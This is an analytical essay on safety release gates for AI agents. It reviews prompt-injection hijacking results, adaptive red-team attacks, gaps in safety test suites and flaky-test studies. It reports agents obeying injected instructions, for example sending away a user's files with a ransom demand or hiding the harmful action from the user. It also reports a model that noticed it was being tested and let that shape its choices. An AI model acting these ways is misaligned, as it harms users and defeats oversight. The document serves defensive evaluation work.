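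The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, measured how retrying attacks affected agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests in AgentDojo, an open-source framework that simulates an agent's work with email, travel bookings, messages and bank accounts. The testers hid five malicious tasks in the data the agent read. On average, the agent carried out the attacker's task 57% of the time when each attack was tried once and 80% of the time when each was tried 25 times.

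The 80% figure is surprisingly low. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 attempts at a task failing would be less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 attempts would be almost 100%. But a fifth of the attacks failed even after 25 attempts. If attempts at the same task are independent, at least one task must have had a success rate of about 6% or less per attempt. For example, rates of 98%, 95%, 85%, 6% and 1% would fit, because they average 57% over one attempt and 80% over 25. CAISI's breakdown shows that attacks did succeed far more often than average on some tasks and far less often on others.

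Results for later models show the same gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat give figures for two earlier Claude models. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic compared several developers' models. The Opus 5 figures come from the September card. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt average.

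| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, as measured | If every attempt had the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% over 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% over 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% over 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% over 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% over 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% over 15 | 6% |

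The rows come from different test suites, so they can't be used to rank the models. In every row, the average success rate for one attempt understates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed, and the formula overstates it because in some scenarios nearly every attempt fails. A team therefore has to measure repeated attempts directly.

A team setting a release gate also has to decide whether to count attempts or scenarios. For the July card, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, to test Opus 5 as a coding agent. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but 13 scenarios had at least one success. A gate that allows 1% of attempts to succeed would pass this model, although an attacker with 200 attempts could break about a third of the scenarios. By the rule of three, an attack could still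 work up to 1.5% of the time in any one of the other 27.

### What a public competition found

An automated attacker's training limits the attacks it can invent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that the paper counts. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

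These rates could overstate the danger in ordinary use, because participants saw the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers often don't. But the rates also understate how often agents took the harmful action, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. A release gate should count the harmful action whether or not the agent conceals it.

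The competition's models date from 2025, and newer ones do better. Anthropic's September card gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Fable 5.1's failures were concentrated in tasks where the agent operated a graphical interface. Attacks on those tasks succeeded 4.1% of the time over 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% when the agent wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools directly. The 1.0% average is therefore a poor guide for a team whose agent clicks through web pages.

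### A threshold for each task

Attacks also differ in the damage they do. In the mildest of CAISI's five tasks, the agent sends a harmless email to a stranger. In the worst, it sends away the user's largest files, deletes the originals and emails the user a ransom demand. Suppose a new build cuts the attack success rate on the harmless email task from 90% to 40% but raises the rate on the ransom task from 5% to 45%. If the other three rates stay the same, the average falls by two percentage points, so a gate on the average would record an improvement.

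With a separate threshold for each task, the gate would block this build. The team can work out each threshold from two choices: the number of attempts, *k*, that an attacker could plausibly make, and the highest acceptable chance, *r*, that at least one succeeds. The limit on the failure rate per attempt is then

p = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/k).

If an attacker gets 25 attempts and the acceptable chance of at least one success is 5%, the success rate per attempt can be at most about 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit, a team would need 1,461 trials without a failure. For 100 attempts, the limit falls to 0.05% and the team would need 5,841 trials without a failure. Each additional attempt requires about 58 more such trials.

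Few teams can do that for every task, and they don't need to. A harmless email might justify only an advisory check, which leaves more trials for tasks that move money or data. CAISI warns against dismissing a severe task just because its attack rarely works, and identifies running a malicious script as both frequent and serious. If a limit is too strict to verify by testing, the team can change what the agent can do. A customer-support agent that needs a person's approval for every refund can't send $500 to a stranger on its own, however often an injection gets through. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that restrict agents' capabilities and keep untrusted data from controlling their actions.

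### New attacks on an unchanged model

A fixed suite can make a model look much safer than it is. In CAISI's experiments, the strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for the same model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user's tasks and measured them on held-out tasks, so the higher success rate doesn't come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated environments not used to develop them.

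Anthropic's September card repeats the comparison on newer models. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows results for models with extended thinking and without the extra filter that looks for injected instructions.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, older attacker | Stronger attacker | Scenarios broken, older attacker | Stronger attacker |
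|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 7 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

The stronger attacker raised every rate and reversed the order of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. A team choosing between them with the older attacker would have picked the model that the stronger attacker breaks more often. The absolute rates probably overstate the risk in use, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic describes the test as a useful stress test under a highly permissive threat model. CAISI's held-out tasks are better evidence that new attacks generalise, but that experiment covered only one model, from 2024.

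Fable 5.1's results also depended on a filter outside the model. The filter was meant to prevent misuse for hacking, and it redirected many coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and every successful attack was on a request it answered. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the filter had increased the risk of prompt injection. A release gate should therefore test the whole product with its filters on and record which model answered each request.

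A suite's results also depend on where its attacks came from. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A team that collects its attacks by breaking a cheap open model may therefore end up with a suite that any strong model passes. A long list of successful attacks can also represent only a few distinct weaknesses, because many of the attacks may be close copies. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

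### Failures that no test looks for

Even a suite with strong attacks covers only the situations its designers thought of. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what three agent-safety suites leave out. Their tool, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list possible sequences of tool calls and to write realistic user requests that could lead to harm. To decide whether a failure is new, SafeAudit turns the existing suite's failures into rules about what the agent must or must not do. It adds these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and retests the cases that are still unsafe. Cases that remain unsafe under all the rules count as uncovered.

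More than 20% of the generated cases were not covered. In one of them, the agent replied to the correct invoice email but copied the payment link from a different, possibly malicious, thread. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the uncovered share ranged from 12.8% in a finance setting to 78.0% in one with utility tools. With GPT-5, it ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% across the five settings tested.

SafeAudit generates its cases to provoke failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in use. Most of the generated users have ordinary or ambiguous intentions and no attacker is involved, so the percentages don't measure missing injection attacks either. The method can undercount failures because it drops a case the first time the agent behaves safely, so it tends to lose intermittent failures, as a retry rule does. It can also overcount them, and the judge's errors could account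 for part of GPT-5's low figures. A release team can best use the study as a source of missing test cases, which people can review before adding them to the suite.

Even a suite that contains the right test can miss a failure that is unlikely on any one run. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents BOA, a tool that searches for such failures. BOA explores many of a model's possible continuations, a few tokens at a time, and concentrates on those that look unsafe. When a continuation calls a tool, BOA runs the call in a test environment and continues from the result. In tests on four open models, it found unsafe runs that single runs and small samples had missed.

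A team needs control of the model to use BOA, which ran for up to ten minutes per prompt on a high-end graphics processor in the experiments. Its score in those tests was the share of explored runs that were safe. Because the search favours unsafe branches, that share can differ greatly from the share of safe responses that customers get. An unsafe run found this way is a reason to investigate, but a team shouldn't compare the score with a failure-rate threshold.

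A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so a pass may not show how the agent will act in use.

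### Keeping a fixed suite alongside new attacks

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers do. But if the attacks change with every build, a rise in the failure rate could come from the build or from the attacks. Between the July and September cards, Opus 5's failure rate over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The September results added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and also included requests that safety filters had redirected to an older model. A team comparing the two figures could easily mistake the increase for a regression.

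A fixed suite avoids this problem. It takes little enough compute to run on every build, and both builds in a comparison face the same attacks. It also remains useful as a release gate after every build starts passing it, because a near-perfect record makes a sudden failure easier to notice. Such a suite is less useful for comparing models. Anthropic stopped reporting an older benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores barely distinguished one from the next. If a developer accidentally deletes the part of the system prompt that tells the agent to ignore instructions in emails, old attacks may start working again, and the suite can catch the mistake within minutes.

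A suite built from attacks that worked on the current build can make a new build look safer when it isn't. Suppose testers find 100 attacks that each worked once on the current build. Some of them worked partly by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they came from, many failed, although at least half still worked on the more robust models. If half of the 100 would work again, a new build that is just as vulnerable will resist about 50 of them, and the team may think it has halved the vulnerability. Gray Swan's benchmark has a related bias because its attacks are often tailored to the models that participants attacked in the competitions, so Anthropic leaves those models out. For a fair comparison, the team should rerun each attack several times on both builds.

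Developing new attacks takes longer than running a fixed suite, so it suits releases better than every merge. A team can sensibly run the fixed suite as a hard gate on each build, and have people or an automated attacker look for new weaknesses before a major release or after a change to the model, its tools or its main instructions. The testers can develop attacks on some tasks and measure them on others, as CAISI did. They should have the same number of attempts each time, because otherwise a safer-looking result may only mean that they made fewer attempts. If they make the agent carry out a severe task, the team should hold the release until it has fixed the weakness, even if the fixed suite passes.

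The team then adds successful new attacks to the next version of the fixed suite. Before switching versions, it should run the current build on both to get a baseline for the new one. If the testers find nothing, the team should follow Kaur and count each person's adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many attempts it contained.

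## What studies of flaky tests show about false alarms and reruns

When a gate runs on every build, some failures will be false alarms, and the team has to decide whether to investigate, rerun or ignore each one. Engineers have long faced the same decision with flaky tests in ordinary software. Several companies have published figures on the burden of false alarms, and researchers have measured how many real faults teams miss if they ignore flaky failures.

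### How often ordinary tests fail without a new fault

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and almost 16% of the company's tests had some flakiness. About 84% of the transitions from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Flaky tests could account for most new failures because code changes that broke something were even rarer than flaky results. The 84% isn't quite a false-alarm rate, since a flaky test can also fail because the code is broken.

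Google required every test in a project to pass before a release. Micco gives the example of an average project with about 1,000 tests, where a 1.5% rate of flaky failures means about 15 to investigate. Developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their own change had caused it. Engineers put a lot of work into fixing flaky tests, but new ones appeared about as fast.

In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), Haben, Habchi and colleagues examined 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, from March to December 2022. Every build had at least one test that failed and then passed on a rerun, so a gate that required every test to pass the first time would have blocked all 10,000.

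*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) studied 1,960 open-source Java projects that used GitHub's continuous integration service in 2023 and 2024. Developers reran 52,610 builds, about 1% of the total, and 67.73% of these proved flaky. Developers tend to rerun builds they already suspect are flaky, so this figure doesn't apply to failures in general. About 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and a few needed as many as 20.

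Reruns also take time. The median rerun build took two hours from its first start to its final result, compared with two minutes for other builds. The rerun builds accounted for about 339 years of waiting but only 32 years of computing. Much of the waiting probably came before anyone noticed the failure and started the rerun.

### What a false alarm costs

Leinen, Elsner and colleagues (2024) put a price on flaky tests in *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*. They studied a product with about a million lines of code and 30 developers at CQSE, a German software company. Their model adds up six costs:

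C(total) = C(rerun) + C(investigate) + C(repair) + C(manage) + C(delay) + C(bugs).

The table shows how the model calculates each cost and the monthly figure at CQSE.

| Cost | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning failed tests | Number of reruns × cost of one | $3 |
| Investigating failures | Developer hours × hourly rate, plus the cost of restarted jobs | $2,558 |
| Repairing flaky tests | Developer hours × hourly rate | $2,250 |
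| Managing flaky tests, such as building a tool to track them | Developer hours × hourly rate | $360 |
| Delays | Extra developer hours × hourly rate, plus losses such as a missed release | Set to $0 |
| Faults that reach customers | Number of faults × average cost | Set to $0 |

The total is $5,171 a month. Leinen and colleagues set the last two costs to zero because CQSE's developers considered them negligible. A team with a safety gate can't do the same, because the gate exists to keep unsafe behaviour from reaching customers.

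The average investigation took 2 minutes 16 seconds, which costs $5.67 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. This figure is probably low because it leaves out the time developers lose when they switch between tasks. Leinen and colleagues cite an average of $9.60 from an earlier study at Microsoft. *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting* (Lam, Godefroid and colleagues), another Microsoft study, reports that developers often spend hours on a failure before finding that it has nothing to do with their change.

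One investigation cost as much as about 24,000 automatic reruns. The paper gives the cost of a rerun as 0.02 cents in some places and $0.02 in others. The correct figure is 0.02 cents, because the average test took 19.31 seconds on a machine that cost $0.044 an hour, and 19.31/3,600 × $0.044 ≈ $0.00024.

The paper's main result is that flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developer time, with 1.1% spent on investigation, 1.3% on repair and 0.1% on tools. The investigation figure comes from six months of data. The repair figure is the highest the researchers reported for any single year in five years of records. Using their five-year average of 1.04% instead would lower the total to about 2.3%.

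CQSE's developers also had good reason to expect a false alarm when a test failed. Staff recorded the causes of 686 failed runs on the main and release branches and attributed 206 to flaky tests and 83 to tests that failed consistently. A developer who dismissed every test failure as flaky would have been right about 70% of the time but would have missed every real regression.

### Four ways to handle flaky tests

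Leinen and colleagues use their cost model to compare four simplified strategies.

| Strategy | What the team does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rerun | Reruns a failed test many times before reporting a failure | Computing, plus missed faults if the product itself is unreliable |
| Immediate fix | Investigates and repairs a flaky test when it first fails | Investigation and repair |
| Quarantine | Ignores the results of tests known to be flaky | Missed faults |
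| Investigation only | Leaves developers to judge each failure themselves | Investigation, plus faults they wrongly dismiss |

The researchers derived the comparison from the model and didn't test the strategies against each other. They expect investigation only to suit small or young projects, where flaky tests are rare.

CQSE originally reran each failed user-interface test once, which allowed about 52% of all its test pipeline runs to pass when they would otherwise have failed. Because reruns required so few resources, the company raised the limit to five and began reviewing the most failure-prone tests once a week. Over the next five months, 449 of 9,417 pipeline runs (4.8%) needed more than one rerun to pass. Under the old limit, these runs would have failed and someone would have had to investigate them.

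The later data also suggest that reruns are not independent. The researchers had assumed independence when they estimated that 66.63% of pipelines would fail because of flaky tests with no reruns and 3.41% with one. By that estimate, about 5% of the affected pipelines would still fail after one rerun. In the five months after the change, the actual share was 12%. The periods differ, but a gap like this would arise if the cause of a failure, such as an overloaded machine, often lasted into the next run.

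CQSE's developers noticed no increase in undetected bugs after the change. This is weak evidence that the extra reruns were harmless, because five months is a short time and a fault hidden by reruns is hard to notice.

Other companies combine reruns with quarantine. Google reported a failure in a test labelled flaky only after the test failed three times in a row. Micco points out that a developer whose change really broke a 15-minute test therefore had to wait 45 minutes to find out. Another Google tool automatically quarantined tests that became too flaky and filed a bug report for each. Micco warns that this could easily hide a real race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a certain order.

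The software company Atlassian uses a similar system. Its *Taming test flakiness*, which the software-testing conference EuroSTAR dates to December 2025, attributes up to 21% of failures on the main branch of one large codebase to flaky tests. In another codebase the share was about 15%, and the resulting reruns wasted more than 150,000 developer hours a year. Atlassian's tool retries a failing test, up to a limit, until it passes. If the test is flaky, the tool can quarantine it and give its owners a deadline to fix it. Quarantined tests keep running in the background and return to the gate once they have stayed healthy for long enough.

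Companies usually judge these systems by how many builds they recover. Atlassian counts more than 22,000 recovered builds. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reports that flaky tests caused a failed build on about one in 11 commits before the company introduced its system. Slack's *Handling flaky tests at scale* reports that test job failures fell from 57% to less than 5% after the company began suppressing flaky tests automatically. These figures measure how much less often developers saw failures, but not how many real faults passed along with the false alarms, so a gate that passed every build would score perfectly.

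### Real faults behind flaky failures

The Chromium study measured what a team would lose by ignoring flaky tests. Chromium's system reruns a failing test up to five times. If all the reruns fail, it treats the failure as a real fault and blocks the build. If any rerun passes, it labels the test flaky and lets the build continue.

Over the nine months, 2,343 tests revealed a fault, and 897 of these (38.3%) were flaky in at least one other build. Haben and colleagues summarise this as flaky tests revealing more than a third of regression faults, but they counted tests, not faults, and one fault can make many tests fail. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a fault (73%), every test that caught the fault was flaky in another build. If the team had quarantined all those tests beforehand, the suite would not have flagged any of these builds.

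#### A predictor that was 99% precise

Haben and colleagues also tried a more selective approach, training a model to recognise flaky tests from the words in their source code. They trained it on the first 8,000 builds and applied it to failures in the last 2,000. When the model labelled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time. But it also gave that label to 1,768 of the 2,320 failures caused by real faults (76.2%), which a team relying on the labels would have ignored.

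The precision was high because almost all the failures were flaky. The last 2,000 builds had 217,503 flaky failures and 2,320 real ones, so labelling every failure flaky would have been 98.9% precise. Precision is therefore a poor way to judge a filter that decides which alarms to ignore. The team needs to know what share of the real faults the filter discards.

About a quarter of the missed failures came from tests with a history of flakiness. The predictor correctly labeled those tests flaky but didn't account for the possibility that they could also catch a fault. The rest came from tests with no such history in the training data. The researchers then trained models on individual failures, which reduced the number of missed faults but let through more false alarms.

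| What the model learned from | Real failures it would ignore | Flaky failures it would still report |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of flaky and reliable tests | 76.2% | 1.1% |
| Source code linked to individual failures | 20.3% | 8.7% |
| The same, plus running time and past flakiness | 42.3% | 1.3% |

The second model missed the fewest faults, but it would have sent developers nearly 19,000 false alarms alongside about 1,850 real failures. Haben and colleagues concluded that none of the models was good enough for Chromium to use.

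Some companies already give developers a flakiness score based on a test's past results. For *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, Habchi, Haben and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners. One engineer liked being able to move on when a test was scored as 90% flaky. This is risky, as the Chromium results show, because the score doesn't explain the current failure.

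#### Crash reports from Firefox

In *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, Rahman and Rigby (2018) compared test results with crash reports from Firefox builds to look for harm to users. The table gives the median number of crash reports per build. The study gives one figure for builds that passed every test.

| Test results | Beta builds | Production builds |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 2 | 2 |
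| At least one test failed | 508 | 291 |
| Flaky tests | 514 | 234 |
| Failures in tests that had often failed before | 585 | 780 |

Builds with flaky failures had median crash figures close to those for builds with any kind of failure. If flaky failures were only noise, these builds should have crashed about as rarely as builds that passed everything. Failures of tests that fail often (last row) went with the most crashes, which is evidence against dismissing such tests.

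But the study can't show that ignoring the failures caused the crashes. A build with more users will produce more crash reports even if its quality is the same, and a median of two suggests that many of the clean builds may have had very few users. Large changes could also cause both more test failures and more crashes, and a build with a flaky failure may have had consistent failures too. Comparing crashes per user among builds with similar amounts of changed code would give much stronger evidence. The Firefox figures are a good reason to investigate flaky failures, but they provide a poor estimate of how many crashes doing so would prevent.

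#### How often the product is at fault

Repair records show more directly whether a flaky failure came from the test or the product. At CQSE, 75% of 197 repairs changed only the test, 16% changed both the test and the product, and 9% changed only the product. Repairs that changed the product took nearly half the total repair time.

Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, found a lower share at the software company SAP. They used three language models to sort 559 reports of fixed flaky tests by cause, and attributed only 36 (6%) to defects in the application. The most common cause, at 23%, was concurrency, or problems with the timing of simultaneous operations. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because CQSE's includes any repair that changed product code, while SAP's leaves out product faults filed under another heading, such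 as concurrency or memory errors. Both studies leave out flaky tests that nobody managed to fix.

Habchi and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who described a test that failed intermittently because of a memory problem. She said her team detected such failures when they appeared on customers' premises. The team then reran the test many times and reproduced the fault, so the intermittent failure was not a false alarm.

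### Failures that arrive together

Flaky tests often fail in groups. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2025) analysed an existing dataset of 10,000 test-suite runs for each of 24 Java projects. They clustered flaky tests that tended to fail in the same runs. Of the 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to a cluster, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. In one example, two tests failed in exactly the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because a server had refused a connection. Network problems contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters, and unreliable outside services or libraries contributed to 14.

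Only 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had any clusters, and a few large projects account for most of the 75%. Shared causes can also affect tests in more than one project. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 649 projects in OpenStack, a collection of open-source cloud software, and found 1,535 flaky tests that affected more than one project. It also found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects but stable in others, so the test code can't fully explain the flakiness.

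Clustering changes how often a gate raises a false alarm. If 14 tests each fail in 1% of runs independently, about 13% of runs will have at least one failure. If they always fail together, only 1% of runs will. An immediate rerun is also less likely to help when failures cluster because, for example, a server that refused the first connection may still be down.

In a safety suite, either an outage at the model provider or a real regression can produce a cluster of failures. A cluster is a good reason to look for a single cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is harmless. Reviewers can usually identify the cause from the logs, because an outage leaves error messages and a regression leaves unsafe actions.

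### Where the comparison with safety tests breaks down

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares agent tests that have changing results to flaky tests in conventional software. But the usual ways of handling flaky tests depend on assumptions about the cause that often don't hold for safety tests.

Leinen and colleagues say that developers can ignore a flaky failure when deciding whether to merge a change if the fault behind it is older than the change. Suppose a customer-support agent obeys a hidden refund instruction in 5% of trials, and did so before today's edit. The edit didn't cause the fault, so blocking the merge would only delay unrelated work. But customers would still be exposed to the 5% rate after a release. A team can compare each edit with the baseline before merging it, and separately require every release to stay below a fixed failure rate.

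Engineers also commonly assume that the test is at fault. CQSE's repair records support this for user-interface tests, where three-quarters of the repairs did not change the product. In a safety suite, some failures do come from the test, such as when a judge mislabels a refusal or a server times out. But when a person has confirmed that a response is unsafe, the fault is in the product, which generated the response and could generate it again for a customer. Bhardwaj argues that test frameworks for agents should treat variation as a feature of the system instead of a defect to suppress. That is sensible for test design, but a tendency to comply with some harmful requests is still a defect in the product, even if it appears only occasionally.

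The Chromium study can't show how many intermittent faults a rerun policy misses, because its definition of a fault excludes them. If a build answers one prompt unsafely 20% of the time, at least one of five reruns will almost certainly be safe, so Chromium's system would label the test flaky and let the build continue. The 76.2% of failures that the predictor would have missed were all consistent, and consistent failures are the easiest to confirm.

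A failed safety trial also leaves better evidence than most flaky failures, because someone can read the response or the log of actions. Developers rerun an ordinary test because they often can't tell what went wrong the first time. For a short response, checking the judge's label might take no longer than CQSE's average investigation of just over two minutes. It would also show whether the response was actually unsafe, which a rerun usually can't do.

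Google's developers learned to dismiss test alarms that were usually false, and reviewers of safety failures are likely to do the same if most of the flags they check are false. *The Art of Managing Flaky Tests at Scale* (2025), a talk about a year-long effort at a large engineering organisation, describes adjusting the sensitivity of failure alerts for this reason. For a safety gate, a more accurate judge or more trials would reduce false alarms without making the gate easier to pass.

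Computing is also cheaper than labour in safety evaluations, although the gap is smaller than at CQSE. The trials in Bhardwaj's experiments cost about 3 cents each, more than 100 times as much as a rerun at CQSE, but the $5.67 that CQSE spent on one investigation would still pay for about 190 trials. A safety team should use the extra trials to measure the failure rate more precisely.

Google also had a tool that detected changes in how flaky each test was and tried to identify the edit responsible. This approach suits safety tests better than retries or quarantine because a change in flakiness can mean a change in the product's failure rate. If a prompt produced two unsafe responses in its last 200 trials and now produces six in 20, the team should investigate, even though most responses are still safe.

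## Case studies of release gates on language-model products

Few published studies follow a release gate on a real language-model product. The most detailed study covers one product for four weeks, during which the product's safety score never affected a decision. The other evidence comes from experiments with deliberately damaged builds and from companies' accounts. Two of these accounts describe changes that passed their tests but had to be reversed.

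### Thirty-eight runs of one gate

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, studied an assistant for marketing analysis in which eight specialised agents pass work to one another. The company used it internally and had not yet released it to customers. Every merge into the main copy triggered a set of test conversations, and the gate then checked five requirements:

- At least 80% of tests succeed.
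- The assistant keeps track of the context in at least 90% of multi-turn research tests.
- 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds.
- At least 95% of safety tests pass.
- At least 80% of answers that need outside sources cite them.

The gate promotes a build that meets all five targets, holds one that narrowly misses a target for an engineer to examine, and orders a rollback if any measure falls below 70% of its target. Maiorano describes the 95% safety target as near-zero tolerance, but it allows one in 20 safety tests to fail. The gate orders a rollback on safety grounds only if the pass rate falls below 66.5%, which means more than a third of the safety tests must fail.

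Across 38 runs and more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 builds and held none. It rejected the first two, in which only 50% of the relevant answers cited a source. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. All 38 builds would have passed without the citation measure, but removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision.

This comparison can't show that the full gate catches the right builds, because it counts a build as a severe failure if the full gate rejected it, which gives the full gate a perfect score by definition. Maiorano also explains the citation threshold as a way to separate these two builds from normal variation, so they aren't an independent test of it. No promoted build led to a rollback in a later run, but the later runs used the same gate, and the product had no outside customers who could have reported a problem.

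### A safety score that never moved

The safety score ranged from 96% to 100%. Runs with the same number of tests always had the same safety score, while task success varied.

| Tests in the suite | Runs | Safety score | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 1 | 96% | 98.0% |
| 59 | 9 | 97% | 98.3% to 100% |
| 83 | 3 | 98% | 96.4% |
| 86 | 9 | 97% | 94.2% to 100% |
| 88 | 4 | 98% | 94.3% to 100% |
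| 106 | 8 | 96% | 91.5% to 100% |
| 133 | 2 | 97% | 95.5% to 98.5% |

Maiorano doesn't give the number of safety tests, but the percentages narrow it down. If the 97.0% for the 59-test suite is accurate to one decimal place, the suite had 33 safety tests and one failed. If it is rounded to a whole percentage, there were either 29 to 39 safety tests with one failure, or 58 or 59 with two. In each case, one more failure would have taken the score below 95%. In seven of the 36 runs that ended in promotion, one more failed safety test would have made the gate hold the build, even though the safety measure looks irrelevant in the recalculation.

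A gate of 33 tests can't measure safety precisely. If it allows one failure, a build with a true failure rate of 5% passes about half the time, and one with a rate of 10% passes about 14% of the time. Maiorano reports a 95% confidence interval of 96.8% to 97.4% for the average safety score, but that calculation treats 38 runs of largely repeated tests as independent measurements. One failure in 33 tests is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 14%.

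The identical scores also make it unclear whether the team measured safety afresh each time. If each of the 33 tests independently had a 1-in-33 chance of failing, a run would have exactly one failure 37% of the time. Nine such runs in a row would happen about once in 7,000 attempts. A more likely explanation is that the same test failed every time, perhaps because the assistant's input filter follows fixed rules. The team may also have reused an earlier result. The published results don't show which explanation is correct, but a list of the safety tests that failed in each run, with the responses, would.

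If the same test did fail every time, the gate was passing every build with a known weakness. A percentage threshold allows this because it limits only the number of failures, regardless of whether they are new. Teams can prevent it by comparing each build's failed tests with the previous build's and requiring someone to approve each known failure.

Models often score very high on older safety suites. In its safety report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says its standard test for disallowed content is relatively saturated and no longer useful for detecting incremental changes.

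Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts on 60 individual tests with those of two people, who agreed with it 67% and 63% of the time. Agreement was slightly better than chance for one person and no better than chance for the other. But 16 of the 20 failures were slow responses and the other four were errors in routing or in extracting the measurements, none of which a reader can see in the text. None was a safety failure, so the comparison provides no evidence about how many unsafe responses the gate missed.

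Running more safety trials would have been practical. Each additional test added about six seconds to a run, so the 299 trials needed to support a 1% limit would have taken about half an hour, even if run one at a time.

### Deliberately damaged builds

A team can test a gate with a seeded regression, which means damaging a build on purpose and checking whether the gate blocks it. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) uses this method on a support-ticket system in which GPT-4.1 chose a queue for each ticket and decided whether to escalate it. The system's rules included a ban on asking customers for their passwords.

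Maiorano made two damaged versions of the prompt. One shifted how the system sorted tickets, and the other removed key safety rules. Each version ran on 60 tickets from a customer-support dataset and 60 from an IT dataset. The published rates correspond to these numbers of rule violations:

| Build | Customer support | IT | Gate's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 of 60 | 4 of 60 | Used as the baseline |
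| Altered sorting | 7 of 60 | 5 of 59 | Fail on both |
| Safety rules removed | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | Fail on both |

Removing the safety rules raised the share of tickets with a violation by 97 percentage points in one dataset and 93 in the other. The gate caught both increases. The system's sorting accuracy rose slightly in both datasets without the rules, which shows the value of measuring safety separately.

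When every response breaks a rule, five tickets are enough to reveal the problem and almost any threshold will block the build, so a failure this complete doesn't show how sensitive the gate is. A more realistic regression might raise the failure rate from 3% to 5%. A gate that allows up to three failures in 60 trials would block the worse build about 35% of the time and the better one about 11% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team would need about 1,190 trials per build if it used separate prompts for each build.

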